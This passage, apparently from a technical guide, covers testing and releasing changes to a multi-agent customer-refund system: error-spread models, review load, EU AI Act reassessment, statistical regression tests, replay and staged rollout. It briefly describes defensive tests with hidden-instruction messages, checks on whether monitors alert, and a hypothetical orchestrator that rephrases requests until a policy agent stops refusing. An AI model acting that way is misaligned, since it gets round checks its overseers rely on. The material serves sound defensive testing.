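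New links can also make an agent lose information. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) planted identifiers in software and data tasks and measured how far they travelled through a team of agents. Topology explained between 7 and 40 percent of the variation. Losses were concentrated where an agent merged several inputs, because it tended to drop a requirement that came from only one of them. In one example, a configuration agent specifies a verified software image, a security agent names a different one, and the agent that combines their work leaves out the verified image but still produces a valid file. The four models were small or older, and each task had its own topology, so the study compares similar tasks rather than one task rewired in different ways. It still suggests a test for the refund orchestrator, which merges the work of several agents. The test is whether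 the payment agent learns that a technician must confirm the fault when only policy lookup mentions that condition.

### When errors grow

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, propose a formula for when a single false claim will start to spread. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it, in one round, to another agent that reads its output. Let $\delta$ be the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in that round. The link matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. While few agents hold the claim,

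$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where $\mathbf{s}(t)$ lists each agent's probability of holding the claim at round $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's own probability forward. The claim spreads if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix. Roughly, this is how strongly the links multiply whatever passes along them.

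The refund desk's eigenvalue can be worked out by hand. The orchestrator starts with the number 2 and each of the four workers starts with 1. Every number is then replaced with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, so the orchestrator gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each worker gets 2. Every number has doubled, so the eigenvalue is 2.

If an engineer links the workers in a ring, each can also exchange messages with two others. If the orchestrator starts with the number $h$ and each worker starts with 1, then after one step the orchestrator has 4 and each worker has $h + 2$. For all the numbers to grow by the same factor $\lambda$, we need $\lambda h = 4$ and $\lambda = h + 2$. Together these give $\lambda^2 - 2\lambda = 4$, so $\lambda = 1 + \sqrt{5} \approx 3.24$.

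If $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.5, then $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.4 with the original links, which is below $\delta$. Each round multiplies the error by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it slowly dies out. With the ring, $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.65. Each round then multiplies the error by about 1.15, so it doubles in five rounds, even though the engineer has changed no prompt, model or permission. The growth levels off because the full equations account for agents that already hold the claim. With these numbers, each agent ends up with roughly a one-in-five chance of holding it.

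The paper's measurements don't support a threshold in this range. Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ from runs with five agents and five rounds, repeated 20 times for each topology. They used a random codeword as the "error" and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. The fitted $\delta$ was between 0 and 0.025. In further fits to attack logs and to two frameworks running without defences, $\delta$ never exceeded 0.10, a fifth of the value assumed above. One framework with a hub and workers had $\beta = 0.42$ and $\delta = 0.08$. With those values, $\beta\rho(A)$ at the refund desk is 0.84, about ten times $\delta$, before anyone adds the ring. Errors would already be spreading, and the ring would only increase their growth per round from a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3.

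The codeword runs may understate recovery, because an agent might reject a false claim but has no reason to reject a meaningless tag. But estimated recovery was also low in the attack logs, where the spreading content was a harmful instruction. Each codeword curve had only four points and the model has two adjustable parameters, so a close fit is weak evidence for the model.

The condition is misleading for a one-way chain. If no output ever returns to an earlier agent, the largest eigenvalue is 0 and the formula never predicts growth. Yet the codeword reached 92 percent of agents in the chain runs, because an error can spread without multiplying if each agent passes it to the next. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. A reviewer can reasonably use the eigenvalue to compare two proposed sets of links that contain loops, but shouldn't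 treat a value below a threshold as grounds for approving a release.

Their direct experiments are more useful for review. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions, as a careless prompt edit might, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six popular frameworks, every agent did, even in some teams that included a reviewer. In the two frameworks built around a hub, a false notice given to the hub reached every agent, while one given to a worker reached 10 to 16 percent of agents. Tier 1 therefore excludes the orchestrator's prompt from automatic approval. Tier 4 includes runs with a deliberate error because a team can repeat this test on its own system without estimating $\beta$ or $\delta$.

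### Does approval prevent failures?

Many engineers who have worked under a change advisory board, a committee that must approve every release, would object that it slows everyone down without making anything safer. There is good evidence for this from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how organizations deliver software. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of DORA data from more than 31,000 professionals. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, approval by a board or senior manager outside the team made delivery performance worse. The researchers found no evidence that it was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in live use. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that such approval made an organization 2.6 times as likely to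 be a low performer.

DORA attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. A large batch has a bigger effect on the live system when it goes wrong. DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, so a board could easily have approved the edit to the intake prompt.

The data are correlations, so they can't rule out that some companies set up boards because their systems were already failing. They are also from before companies ran agents. But Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a later study, had similar findings. Effective change management went with much better availability, while sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or failure rates, so heavy approval for everything seems to be useless.

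DORA recommends replacing board approval with peer review and automated checks. A colleague reviews each change during development, which also meets the common regulatory requirement that nobody approves their own work. Tests and monitoring catch bad changes early, and software flags high-risk changes for further review. The board can then spend its time coordinating teams and making decisions that trade business risk against speed.

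The five tiers largely follow this advice, since no committee reviews changes to wording or capability. The exception is that changes to approval points and monitors need a reviewer from outside the team. DORA's results neither support nor refute this exception, because they cover external approval in general and don't separate out changes to controls. The part of the advice about automation is also harder to follow with agents, because a test that passes once may fail on the next run.

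An operator can check whether the process has become too heavy by measuring how long changes wait in each tier and what share pass without manual approval, as DORA suggests. AWS warns that teams bypass a process they find too slow and create an informal one with no records. If a tier 5 review takes three weeks, people will probably start describing threshold changes as wording changes.

### When AI writes the changes

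Peer review depends on peers having time to read, and AI has made changes much faster to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief ordered engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the main program. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

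The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after release both stayed flat. This is evidence against the view that less human review must lead to more failures. It comes from one company, though, and people reverse only the changes whose effects they notice. They notice a broken build within the hour, but a prompt edit that makes an agent wrongly refuse 2 percent more refunds could run for months, because most of those customers would give up and complaints from the rest would look ordinary.

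*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations and found that review generally declined as the signs of automation increased. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

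Reviewers are also using AI. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and only 1 percent had no experience of AI review. A quarter used it to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on, which seems a good use for the refund desk too. Letting an AI reviewer approve a wider permission seems riskier, because if it runs on the same model as the agents, it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way they do.

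The shop therefore has to plan around its reviewers' limited time. It could work out how many tier 3 to 5 changes they can properly read in a week and hold back the rest, however fast AI produces them. It could also require reviewers to answer a question in writing before approving each change, such as "What is the most money this could lose in a day?", though they could still answer carelessly.

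### When the law requires a new assessment

For some systems, the law also determines when a change needs a new review. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or judges whether someone can get credit, to carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market or into use. This is a formal check against the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or uses it under its own name.

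Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change made after release counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

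Providers can therefore avoid some repeat assessments by planning ahead. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so a provider of an ordinary multi-agent system has good reason to describe expected changes too, such as moving to the next version of a model after specified tests.

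The refund desk is probably not high-risk, and the Act's category for credit decisions excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But suppose the shop links the fraud check to its checkout page and uses the risk rating to decide which customers may pay in instalments. The agent's prompt and model are unchanged, yet the shop is now using the rating to help judge creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The engineer who added the link might see only a small topology change, so the tier 4 review form should include a question about whether anyone will use an output for a new purpose.

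None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit and hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, but only until their design changes significantly. An operator that hopes to rely on the exemption will need a record of the system as it was when the rules began to apply.

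The United States has a more developed version of advance planning for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might retrain software that reads chest X-rays on images from a new scanner, and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as before with no more false alarms. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which may require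 a new submission.

A company can use the same idea for tier 2 changes that no regulator oversees. The refund desk's owners could agree in advance that the main model may move to the provider's next version if the new version matches the old one on 1,000 past cases, holds the same refunds for approval and costs at most 10 percent more. An engineer could then make the switch without another meeting, as long as the tests are reliable enough to distinguish a worse model from a poor result caused by chance.

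## Testing a change when the same input gives different outputs

Suppose the shop tries the provider's next model on its 1,000 past cases. The old version gets 950 right and the new one gets 940. The new model may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance, since the old version would probably not score exactly 950 again if someone reran it.

A single run of a single case is weak evidence that an agent handles that case reliably. If an agent handles a certain kind of complaint correctly four times out of five, it passes a one-run test 80 percent of the time, and its operator then releases an agent that mishandles about one in five complaints of that kind. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 software repair tasks, 60,000 runs in all. With nothing changed between repetitions, each configuration's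 best and worst scores on the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation, because details such as how a server batches requests and rounds numbers still affect the result. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then went on to different solutions.

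An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. One configuration solved an average of 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. An agent handling refunds gets one attempt per customer, so the "at least once" figure would overstate its performance. A stronger model had a smaller gap between its average, 63.5 percent, and the share of tasks it solved all five times, 49.1 percent.

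### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Testers have to define success before they can count successes. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many different answers to the same request may be acceptable. At the refund desk, it is therefore easier to check what happened than what the agents wrote. Ordinary software can check how much money went out, to which card, and whether the case stopped for a human. Judging whether a refusal letter is clear takes a person or another language model, and the judge's mistakes also affect the measured success rate. If the judge wrongly rejects one good answer in twenty, an agent that is right 95 percent of the time will appear to be right about 90 percent of the time.

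Once success is defined, the test checks a claim about a rate, such as "the agent handles at least 85 percent of these cases correctly". *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives such a test three possible verdicts. The software computes a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs scores 90 percent, but the result is inconclusive because the interval runs from about 79 to 96 percent. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85 percent, so the agent passes. Bhardwaj's release gate deploys on a pass, blocks on a fail and sends inconclusive results to a person.

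To find out whether a new version is worse than the old one, the shop has to choose three numbers: the smallest fall it wants to catch, how often it will accept a false alarm, and how often it will accept missing a real fall. The number of runs needed of each version is then

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p_b$ is the old success rate, $p_c$ the new one and $\delta$ the difference between them. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.645 for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5 percent in a one-sided test, which looks only for falls, and 1.282 for a miss rate $\beta$ of 10 percent. For a fall from 95 to 90 percent:

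$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 471$$

So the shop needs about 470 runs of each version. Detecting a fall to 85 percent would take only about 150, but detecting a fall to 94 percent would take about 8,900, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. With 1,000 runs of each version, the shop can reliably detect a fall of about three points. The test might miss a two-point fall, which at 10,000 requests a day would mean 200 extra wrong decisions daily.

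Bhardwaj's full rule is weaker because it returns "fail" only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is also at least $\delta$. If the true fall is exactly five points, the observed fall will be smaller than that about half the time. With 471 runs of each version, the rule would return "fail" in about 50 percent of tests, "inconclusive" in 40 percent and "pass" in 10 percent. The shop therefore gets the promised miss rate of 10 percent only if it also holds back releases with inconclusive results.

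Running both versions on the same cases gives more information per run. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one 930. If these were scores on two unrelated sets of cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. But suppose 40 cases went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. This is McNemar's test. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses it to compare two modes of several repair agents, but warns that the test treats each outcome as fixed, so it does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. Some of the 40 cases would come out right on a second try, so an engineer should rerun them before looking for the cause of each one.

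Rare harms need a different calculation because a test may show no failures. If an agent sent money to the wrong account in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. Zero failures in 300 runs therefore only shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. At the refund desk, that could still mean 100 misdirected payments a day. Showing that there is less than one a day would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A fixed limit in the payment software, such as allowing refunds only to the original card, gives better protection against such harms, and engineers can test that software directly.

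### Getting an answer from fewer runs

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to stop once the answer is clear. But engineers who check an ordinary significance test after every run and stop when they like the result will have an error rate far above the stated 5 percent. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, sets stopping points that account for repeated checking.

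The test keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a 90 percent success rate than a 95 percent one. Each success adds $\ln(0.90/0.95)$, or −0.054, and each failure adds $\ln(0.10/0.05)$, or 0.693, so one failure cancels about 13 successes. With the same error rates as before, the new version passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. An agent that succeeds on its first 42 runs passes without further testing. The test takes about 120 runs on average whether the true rate is 95 or 90 percent, while a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 220. It takes longer if the true rate is somewhere in between, so the shop should set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it.

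Both figures are lower than 470 partly because they treat the old version's 95 percent as known. If that rate came from a small sample, the error rates no longer hold. Bhardwaj's example, a fall from 90 to 80 percent, gives an average of 52 runs for a sound agent and 34 for a worse one. The paper's formulas give about 54 for both with the same numbers, so it is sensible to expect to need roughly half as many runs.

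Another approach is to measure more about each run than whether it succeeded. Bhardwaj reduces the record of a run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. This could reveal that the fraud check had stopped looking up customers' histories, even if its ratings on the test cases were still correct.

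Teams can also reuse recorded runs. For example, they can check a new rule such as "no order receives more than $200 in total without approval" against all of last month's 300,000 refunds without calling a model. But old recordings don't show how a new prompt would behave.

Bhardwaj tested these methods with five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4) in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and coding. The 7,605 trials cost $227. One part of the study compared five ways of checking for a regression. It used four of the models and repeated each check 25 times for ten pairs of model and scenario.

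| Method | New runs per check | Cost saving | Reported detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0% |
| SPRT | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| SPRT and fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| The same, with the number of runs adjusted to the agent's variability | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The largest savings are not like-for-like. The agents succeeded in every run of this comparison, and Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults for the methods to find. With no failures, the SPRT always stops after the same number of successes, which is why it took 22 runs every time. Testing an agent that sometimes fails would take more runs. The 0 percent for the methods that count successes does not show a defect in them, since the success rate never fell.

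The fingerprints registered differences in behaviour, but without a known fault nobody can tell how many of these were real problems. An agent that starts writing longer letters gets a new fingerprint even though it may be no worse. The refund desk could use fingerprints to choose which transcripts to read, but shouldn't block a release because of them.

The 100 percent saving comes from making no new runs. According to Bhardwaj's own analysis, a regression test needs new runs of the new version, and only the old version's runs can come from storage. Reusing those would cut the refund desk's runs from 942 to 471, provided that the recordings cover similar cases and nothing else has changed since. The trials were also very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model. Bhardwaj leaves testing multi-agent systems to future work.

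### Replaying a recorded failure

After a failure, rerunning the same case may not show whether a fix works, because the agents might take a different route and avoid the problem by luck. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. An engineer can then replay the case with some steps returning their recorded outputs while others run new code.

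For the $350 order that was refunded in two payments of $175, the recording contains the orchestrator's two requests to the payment agent. An engineer adds a check to the payment software that totals the refunds on each order, then replays the recorded requests. The fix works if the second payment is held for human review. No model runs during the replay, so the result is the same every time and one run is enough.

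Chawla and Koul built six recorded incidents. In one, the agent used the order number as the refund amount. In another, a request to sell about $1,000 of stock became an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the replay test failed the faulty code and passed both the corrected code and harmless edits. They also ran a comparison test that replayed every step from the record. It gave the same result for the faulty and the corrected code because the corrected tool never ran.

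They then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", to see which ones the replay tests would catch. The tests caught 51. No test based on these recordings could have caught another 110, because they altered code that the recorded case never reached or made no difference to its outcome. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. The tests therefore caught every alteration that brought back the recorded failure. But each recording covers only one input, so a check that stops a $350 order might still miss one with a discount code.

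The agents in these incidents used simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together. The incidents also contained no loops, retries or routing among several agents. More fundamentally, a recorded model output can't be used to test a new prompt. If someone edits the intake prompt, the engineer has to run the intake model live several times. Replay is best for changes to permissions, limits and tool code, as long as any live payment tool is connected to a test account.

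### When the average improves and a category gets worse

Repeated runs can establish that a new version is better on average, but this may be the wrong question. Suppose the shop sorts its 1,000 past cases into three categories and scores the intake edit that let nine of the 60 large refunds avoid the approver:

| Category | Cases | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 | 900 | 846 (94%) | 882 (98%) |
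| Refunds above $200, which must stop for a human | 60 | 60 (100%) | 51 (85%) |
| Messages with hidden instructions | 40 | 38 (95%) | 38 (95%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **944 (94.4%)** | **971 (97.1%)** |

The overall score rises by 2.7 points despite those nine refunds. If live requests follow the same pattern, the shop will pay 90 unapproved refunds a day. The category is small, but chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 0 failures to 9 in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 tests.

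*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that repairs software. The study divided 500 tasks into groups of related cases, which it calls slices, and compared the agent's results before and after four changes.

| Change | Average before | Average after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
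| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Prompt: new format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Prompt: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |

These counts probably overstate the damage. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, and a slice could contain as few as five tasks, so one unlucky run was enough. They also grouped the tasks so that the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed on each slice. If the old version succeeded on all five tasks in a slice, the result could only stay the same or get worse, and if one of those successes was lucky, rerunning the old version could also produce a "regression". Muse and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit this variation, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on the same set of tasks still varied at that setting.

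CASPER aims to find the slices that got worse without rerunning every test. It groups tasks into slices using the results of one full run of the old version and ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of its steps spent on testing. After a change, it runs one to four tasks from each slice. A model trained on earlier changes then predicts which slices have got worse, and developers look at those first.

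With one task per slice, the ranking was 8 to 34 percent better than a random order at putting the worse slices near the top. With four tasks per slice, it was 37 to 46 percent better, but four tasks from each of 52 slices is 208 runs, compared with 500 for the full set. Muse and colleagues tested only one agent on one kind of work, and a team needs results from several past changes to train the model. The refund desk could start more simply by running a few cases from every category, such as orders with several items or goods bought as gifts, and then running many more in the categories where the first results look bad.

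### Written requirements and release gates

Somebody has to decide in advance which categories matter and how much loss is acceptable in each. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure for companies that build on a hosted model:

1. Write down what the system must do and what would count as unacceptable, in terms that someone can measure. They call these requirements "production contracts".
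2. Group the test cases by the risk they represent, and run each case several times.
3. Compare each category's result with its own threshold.
4. If any category misses its threshold, hold the update and review it. The team might then adjust the prompt or switch to a fallback.

Their example is an assistant that writes code. Its database code must pass more than 95 percent of tests, all of its structured data must follow the required format, and none of its code may violate the security rules. A high score in one category can't make up for a failure in another. These thresholds are illustrative. No number of test runs could prove that a model always follows a format, so in practice such a threshold has to mean "no failures in a stated number of runs", with ordinary software checking the format again in live use.

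Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks that required structured data varied more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra fields that a program reading them might not expect. One database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the provider had changed something without notice.

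With so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain that failure. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45 percent. The trial shows that a small team can carry out the procedure and find useful differences, but it can't show how often the gates would give the right result. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how many runs a category needs.

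Each category needs enough test cases, so large refunds should make up a far larger share of the test set than of live traffic. With only 60 large refunds, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent even if every one is handled correctly. Testing more categories also produces more false alarms. If the shop tests 20 categories at a 5 percent false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent when nothing has changed. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 5 percent divided by 20, the next smallest below 5 percent divided by 19, and so on. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5 percent, but each category then needs more runs to detect the same fall.

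Test thresholds should include fixed minimums as well as comparisons with the previous version, because losses small enough to pass each comparison can add up over many releases. Test categories cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its tests had missed a regression caused by a prompt change.

### What only the whole system can show

An engineer could apply all of these methods to each agent separately and still miss the most serious failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing at three levels: individual agents, the interactions between them, and the rules that coordinate them. In its example of a single-agent test, the agent reviews medical recommendations. The test replaces the agent's language model with a fixed reply that rejects a dose of insulin, and checks that the agent reports a rejection. This confirms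 that the surrounding code reads the reply correctly, but not that the real model would reject the dose.

Tests with the real model also have a limit, because an agent's inputs change once the agents work together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that each agent's input is text that another agent generates at run time, so tests of the agent alone may cover conditions that never occur in the full system. Outputs that are each valid can also contradict one another when an agent combines them. At the refund desk, policy lookup might correctly report that the customer is owed a refund while the fraud check correctly rates the claim as high risk. The orchestrator then determines whether the refund is paid, and no test of either worker alone would cover that step.

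*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends running all the agents together in a sandbox, in the configuration that will go live, for several rounds of interaction, since some failures take time to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises organizations that deploy such systems to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even if each agent has passed a safety evaluation. Nobody can test every combination, because the number grows exponentially with each added agent, so most of the runs should go to four kinds of behaviour.

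To test handoffs between agents, staff can plant a fact in the customer's message, such as "the technician has not looked at it yet", and trace it as Mazumder and colleagues traced their identifiers, to see whether the payment decision takes it into account. If the fact gets lost, the record of messages shows where. Huo and colleagues recommend automated checks on this record as well as on the final result, because a run can reach the right answer by luck after an agent has ignored a tool's output.

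Policy lookup may refuse a claim, and the orchestrator may then rephrase the question until it gets a different answer. The test should count both refunds granted against the terms and valid claims refused, since a change that reduces one error often increases the other.

**Escalation to humans.** As with any release, the shop should compare which cases stop for approval and what the approver sees. It should also check that no money moves before the approver agrees, and test what happens if a worker crashes or returns nothing. If an orchestrator treats a missing fraud rating as "no risk found", tests in which every worker responds won't reveal the error.

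If a monitor raises no alerts during a test, the agents may have behaved well or the monitor may have stopped working. Staff can tell which by making an agent misbehave in a sandbox and checking whether an alert reaches a person.

Developers seem to neglect this kind of testing. Huo and colleagues report that only about 7 to 8 percent of the tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, performance and resilience. They advise running complete workflows in an environment that closely matches the live one and checking side effects such as changed records and calls to outside services. For the refund desk, this means checking a test bank account's balance as well as the agent's statement that it issued a refund.

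### A test plan for a fifth worker

Suppose the shop makes its temporary translator a permanent fifth worker. The translator needs a link to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's prompt must now explain when to use it. That edit could also affect English requests. The release should contain no other changes, so that any difference in the results comes from the translator or the edited prompt.

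The engineer first replays past incidents against any new code, which costs almost nothing. The translator then processes 300 messages alone, and software checks that every amount, date and order number is unchanged. For example, a German customer's "1.200 Euro" means twelve hundred euros, so a translator that writes "1.2 euros" should fail this check before anyone pays for a test of the whole system.

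The rest of the plan uses all six agents and the monitor, with the payment tool connected to a test account:

| What the test checks | Runs of the new version | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| English requests | 470 | A significant fall from the current baseline |
| Requests in other languages | 470 | A significant fall from the results with the temporary translator |
| Refunds above $200 | 300 in English, 300 in other languages | Any payment without approval, or any approval screen without the clause, the risk rating and the customer's original message |
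| Hidden instructions in other languages | 300 | Any case in which an agent follows them |
| Wrong decisions planted for the monitor | 215 | A significant fall in the share it flags |
| Deliberate mistranslations, such as "not wanted" for "not working" | 50 | More wrong payments than the system's owner agreed to accept beforehand |
| Translator switched off | 50 | Any case that continues without reaching a human |

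The 470 runs come from the earlier calculation for a fall from 95 to 90 percent. The same formula gives about 215 for the monitor if it now flags 90 percent of wrong decisions and the shop wants to detect a fall to 80 percent. The 300 runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate, and the 50 runs with the translator switched off give a looser limit of about 6 percent. The looser limit is acceptable if ordinary code, which behaves the same way every time, sends those cases to a human.

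The table adds up to 2,155 runs, or about $430 if each costs 20 cents. The shop should start with the tests where a single failure blocks the release, since a failure there may make the remaining runs unnecessary. It can stop the first two comparisons early with an SPRT if it has a reliable figure for the old success rate. It can also use recent recordings for the old version's results if nothing has changed since.

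If another team is adding a sixth worker at the same time, the two new agents also need to be tested together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives a counterexample in which new agents each pass a test with the existing ones but are not safe with each other. For example, the translator might replace a customer's name with "the customer" for privacy, while the other team's agent uses names to find duplicate claims. Both would work well with the current four workers, but not with each other.

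When a comparison is inconclusive, the system's owner can order more runs or accept the uncertainty in writing. The owner should not have that choice if a test run issues a large refund without approval. Running the test again until it passes would hide the problem, so the release should wait until someone has found the cause, fixed it and repeated all 600 runs.

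## Releasing in stages and rolling back

Suppose the engineer fixes the fault that let a test run issue a large refund, then completes all 600 runs without finding another. The new version of the refund desk, with its permanent translator, has still never dealt with a real customer. In a staged release, it takes on live work gradually, so a fault the tests missed affects few people before staff notice it.

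### From replay to full release

| Stage | What the new version does | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeats recorded cases, with tool results taken from the recording | Whether a known failure comes back | How the agents handle anything new |
| Shadow run | Works on copies of live requests without affecting anyone | Failures that depend on current requests, timing and load | How customers react, and what its actions would really have done |
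| Canary release | Decides a small share of live cases | Severe or fairly common harm from real actions | Rare harm, and harm that takes weeks to come to light |
| Wider release | Decides a quarter to a half of cases | Smaller rises in harm, and trouble in small groups of customers | Very rare or very slow harm |
| Full release | Decides everything | The effect of its full volume on banks, staff and suppliers | What the old version would have done with the same requests |

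*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar order for safety-critical systems and adds that the team must have tested its rollback and monitoring before the last step.

In a shadow run, both versions receive each request, but only the old version's actions take effect. When the new payment agent calls the payment tool, a stand-in returns "refund issued" and no money moves. The comparison gets weaker as a case goes on because the customer is talking only to the old version. If the new translator asks which of two kettles is faulty, it gets no answer. The shadow agents also need to see the customer's history as it stood before the old version acted. Otherwise the new fraud check would find the refund that the old version issued a few seconds earlier and flag the request as a duplicate.

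Even so, shadow runs find faults that sandbox tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. In each repetition, shadow runs exposed about 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying that the sandbox had not shown. The retry problems never appeared in the sandbox because they depended on live timing. At the refund desk, an orchestrator with a similar fault might resend a payment request whenever the bank is slow to answer. A shadow run would reveal this only if the stand-in payment tool were sometimes as slow as the bank.

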